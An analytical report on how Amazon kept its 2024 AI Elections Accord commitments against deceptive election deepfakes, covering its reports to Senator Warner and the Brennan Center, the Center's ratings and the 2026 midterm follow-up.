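According to the AI Elections Accord's launch announcement, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), each commitment applied only where it was relevant to a company's services. Detection and response, for example, concerned large social or publishing platforms. Amazon's clearest example of such a platform is Twitch, its live-streaming site.

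The exemption for models meant for business use could have excused Amazon from much of the first two commitments, since it sold Titan mainly to companies through Bedrock. Amazon doesn't seem to have relied on the exemption. Most of the detail in its later reports was about its Bedrock models, with less about the platforms that the accord more clearly covered.

The wording made the commitments hard to break except by ignoring them. The companies would be "seeking to" detect fakes and "working toward" attaching machine-readable information "as appropriate". A company that looked for election fakes and missed every one would still have kept the third commitment. Several commitments came with examples of what a company might do but set no minimum.

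The companies also committed to these steps only "through 2024". On a plain reading, Amazon's obligations ended on 31 December 2024, so its later conduct could not break the accord.

Twenty companies signed the AI Elections Accord at its launch. Seven more (Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr) joined later, bringing the total to 27. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, was "notably absent" at the launch, according to the Associated Press (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*).

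### The case for the accord and the case against it

David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, said at the signing that the accord "complements our existing efforts" to build safe AI. His statement did not make clear how much new work Amazon expected to do.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the accord, telling O'Brien and Swenson that each company rightly had its own content policies, that the accord wasn't meant as a "straitjacket", and that nobody in the industry thought companies could find every misleading fake. The accord's loose terms also helped bring in very different companies, including Elon Musk's X, which had sharply cut its moderation teams. Věra Jourová of the European Commission, quoted by the Munich Security Conference (2024), said the Commission would back voluntary action while insisting that companies obey the law. US Senators Mark Warner and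 Lindsey Graham called the accord a constructive step, according to Saliba (2024), in *Tech giants come together to combat deceptive deepfakes ahead of 2024 elections*.

Critics thought the companies had promised too little. O'Brien and Swenson pointed out that the companies had not committed to banning or removing deepfakes. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press said in the group's *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) that technology companies commit to vague standards at every election and then fall short. She wanted more human moderators, including people who know the local language. Lisa Gilbert of the consumer group Public Citizen said in a press release quoted by Saliba that companies should hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video models, until they had adequate safeguards. Amazon released a text-to-video model, Nova Reel, about a month after the November 2024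 US presidential election.

The Brennan Center (2024) argued that the accord could improve the chances of finding and blocking deepfakes before they fooled anyone, if the companies followed through. But the accord did not require companies to report their progress and set no benchmarks for measuring it. The Center asked for monthly reports on things such as the number of staff working on the problem, the amount of AI content removed and the results of risk assessments.

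This last objection has held up best. The companies never agreed on what to measure, so anyone judging Amazon has to rely on what it chose to disclose.

### What Amazon reported

Amazon had three main opportunities to account for its work. The first came in May 2024, when Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to all 26 companies that had signed the pledge by then (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2024). Warner published Amazon's reply with the others on 7 August.

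Amazon's letter led with Titan's invisible watermark. Amazon wrote that the watermark was there "to help reduce the spread of disinformation", in a passage quoted by MeriTalk (2024), a news site covering government technology. The Brennan Center, which summarized the whole letter, also recorded the following points:

- AWS's terms of service prohibited customers from removing the watermark, and Amazon was working on adding Content Credentials.
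- AWS's Responsible AI Policy banned using its AI tools to depict a person's voice or likeness without consent or other appropriate rights, including for unauthorized impersonation.
- Alexa, AWS, Twitch and the Amazon store had policies against misinformation or the use of AI for deception and impersonation.
- Amazon's services used machine learning to detect violations, had staff who reviewed flagged content, and gave users a way to report it. Amazon removed or disabled content that broke the rules.

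The impersonation ban fits the accord well, because a fake video of a candidate would usually violate the ban. The ban is less useful against a made-up notice about polling places that depicts nobody, so Amazon would have to rely on its misinformation rules in that case. The summary doesn't include how many fakes Amazon found or removed.

Amazon did deliver on the Content Credentials, which it began adding to Titan images more than six weeks before the US election.

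In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), a statement from his office, Warner criticized the companies' replies as a group, without singling out Amazon. He complained of a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He said that few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and that the industry lacked a robust system for sharing information about fakes.

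The second opportunity was the accord's website, where signatories could describe their work between February and September 2024. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) has entries from Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, but Amazon, like more than half of the signatories, submitted nothing.

In December 2024, the Brennan Center asked every signatory of the pledge for a statement. Amazon (2025) replied by email on 28 January, twelve days after the deadline. It said it tested its new Nova models for dangerous weaknesses, belonged to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and encouraged outside researchers to report security flaws. It also described the watermarks in Nova Canvas and Nova Reel and the Content Credentials in Canvas.

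Amazon's email does not mention elections. It also does not mention Twitch, Alexa or Titan, the only one of Amazon's three image and video models available for most of 2024. This may be because the Center asked about the White House commitments in the same message, and Amazon seems to have written its reply mainly about those. But the Center also invited companies to address each numbered commitment in turn, and Amazon did not.

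### How the Brennan Center scored Amazon

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each company on each commitment at each of the three reporting opportunities, then used the highest of the three ratings as the combined score. Amazon's missing progress update therefore counted as "not met" on all eight commitments in that round but did not lower its combined scores.

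| Commitment | Reply to Warner, 2024 | Email, January 2025 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Partly met | Met | Met |
| 2. Model assessment | Partly met | Met | Met |
| 3. Detection | Met | Not met | Met |
| 4. Response | Met | Not met | Met |
| 5. Cross-industry work | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 6. Public transparency | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 7. Civil society engagement | Met | Partly met | Met |
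| 8. Public awareness | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Met / partly met / not met | 3 / 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 4 | 5 / 1 / 2 |

Taking the best rating makes every company look better, but the alternative would have been unfair here. The Center's December message asked for "updates or new developments" beyond what companies had already told Warner, so Amazon had no reason to repeat its account of moderation on Twitch. That partly explains the email's four "not met" ratings, and it makes the combined score a better guide to what Amazon claimed.

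The Center accepted companies' statements in good faith and did not check them against outside information, according to the method appendix of *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), so its ratings do not show whether the claims were true. A rating of "Met" meant that a company claimed enough specific actions to cover the commitment. "Partly met" usually meant that it cited broad efforts without enough detail. "Not met" also covered companies that reported nothing, even if they had done the work.

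Comparing Amazon with two other signatories shows how little the totals reveal. Adobe co-founded C2PA, and Anthropic had published its tests of how its models handled election misuse, yet the Brennan Center gave each of them four "met" ratings, one fewer than Amazon. Each also had three "partly met" ratings and one "not met". If a "partly met" counts as half, all three companies tie at 5.5 out of eight.

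### Which ratings hold up

The Center was right to rate Amazon's technology commitment "met", but better evidence was available than what it used. It raised the rating from "partly met" because of Amazon's email about Canvas and Reel, which Amazon launched in December 2024, after nearly all of that year's elections. Titan is better evidence because Amazon watermarked the model's images throughout the year and added the detector and Content Credentials before the US election.

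The rating for model assessment also rose because of the Nova models, but in this case no Titan evidence supports the higher rating. After reading Amazon's 2024 letter, the Center noted that Amazon had not shown that it had evaluated each service for its potential to create or spread election fakes. The email did not show this either. Amazon named only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the models' capacity for deception as test subjects. Its in-house tests covered "a range of threat domains", which may have included elections. On this evidence, "partly met" would be fairer.

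Amazon's rating for detection is the most doubtful of the five. The signatories gave five examples of how a company might find fakes on its platforms: use detection technology, read the provenance marks that other companies' tools add, moderate content, let creators disclose their use of AI, and take reports from the public. Amazon described three of these. The Center gave "met" to companies that had done most of the examples, so Amazon's rating follows from its method. However, Adobe also described three and got "partly met", partly because it had not mentioned moderation.

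One of Amazon's three was the Titan detector, which should count for very little because the commitment was about finding fakes on a company's own platforms, whichever tool had made them. A fake of a candidate posted to Twitch, Amazon's video site, could have been made with any of dozens of models, but the detector could identify only still images made by Titan. The Center's summary does not suggest that Amazon ran the detector on anything people uploaded to its services.

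That leaves general moderation and user reports, which are both useful. Amazon described similar methods in a letter to Senators Shaheen and Scott about intimate images shared without consent, saying it screened public images, video, text and audio with machine learning, keyword filters and human moderators. But moderators can only act on a deepfake if they recognize it as one, and a convincing fake of a politician giving a speech breaks no obvious rule. This commitment, too, seems partly met.

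Amazon's rating for its response to fakes is better supported, because one of the accord's examples is to publish policies, and Amazon had policies. The other example is to give viewers context so they know a realistic clip is AI-made. The Center recorded nothing from Amazon about labeling AI content on Twitch or in the store.

Amazon got "met" for civil society engagement because of one project, the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, which involves the G7, the UN and the OECD. It got only "partly met" for cross-industry work because it listed several memberships but described no action beyond joining. It is hard to see why one project should earn a higher rating than several memberships.

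On the other hand, the "not met" rating for public transparency is a little harsh. The accord's examples of transparency include publishing policies and giving updates on provenance research. AWS had a public policy on impersonation and had announced its watermark, detector and credentials on its website, so Amazon could have argued for partial credit. But it did not contribute to the accord's own public update, which was the simplest way to keep this commitment.

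Amazon offered less evidence of work on public awareness. It told neither Warner nor the Brennan Center about any effort to teach voters about deepfakes. By contrast, Google told Warner that it had put €25 million into media literacy programs, according to the Center.

### Whether anyone made an election deepfake with an Amazon model

The best-known AI fakes of the period include a robocall in President Biden's cloned voice that urged people in New Hampshire not to vote, invented audio of a Slovak candidate discussing how to rig an election, and a deepfake of Taiwan's leading presidential candidate praising his opponents. The Associated Press, the Brennan Center and Warner's office each described some of these cases, and none named an Amazon model as the source. Any documented election deepfake from an Amazon model would be a less famous case.

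Titan could not have made the two audio fakes, because it produced only still images. For pictures, the lack of a known case is weak evidence that Amazon's safeguards worked. A Titan picture of a candidate could have circulated in 2024 without anyone tracing it to Amazon, because news reports often don't identify the tool behind a fake and social networks strip the credentials that would help. People making political fakes may also have preferred other tools, many of which they could use without going through a business cloud service.

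The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election. It warned against taking much comfort from that, because the fakes were likely to improve.

### The 2026 US midterms

On 16 March 2026, Warner wrote to technology companies again, this time about the midterm elections in November. He sent the letter to 17 companies, but not to Amazon, according to *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), a statement from his office.

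Warner's office did not explain how it chose the recipients. They were a mix of AI companies, makers of editing software and social networks, and several, such as Midjourney and Reddit, had never signed the accord. Amazon might have qualified for two reasons, because new customers could still sign up for Canvas and Reel at the time and Twitch distributes video to a large audience.

Amazon would have had a reasonable answer to some of the letter's requests. Warner asked AI companies to attach content credentials to everything their products made, and Canvas already did this for its images. He also wanted "prominent visible watermarks", but Amazon's were invisible. He asked companies to require the same marking from businesses that resell their models, which matters a great deal for a supplier like Bedrock. AWS partly met this request by banning the removal of Titan's watermark. Warner also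 asked for rapid-response channels where journalists and civil society groups could have suspect media checked. Amazon had offered a detector to AWS customers but is not known to have run such a service.

Amazon also does not appear to have renewed the election pledge. The Munich Security Conference, which coordinates the AI Elections Accord, brought technology companies, policymakers and academics together in February 2025 to discuss the accord's future, but the conference's account of the meeting mentions no new commitments. On 17 June 2026, 24 civil society groups published Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), an open letter asking companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections and to publish information on how they carried them out. The groups addressed the letter to technology executives in general and did not name Amazon.

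Amazon had retired Titan, Canvas and Reel by election day on 3 November 2026, so a renewed pledge would have mattered less for its image and video models than in 2024. It would have mattered most for Twitch, Amazon's store and its speech products, which the company had disclosed the least about.
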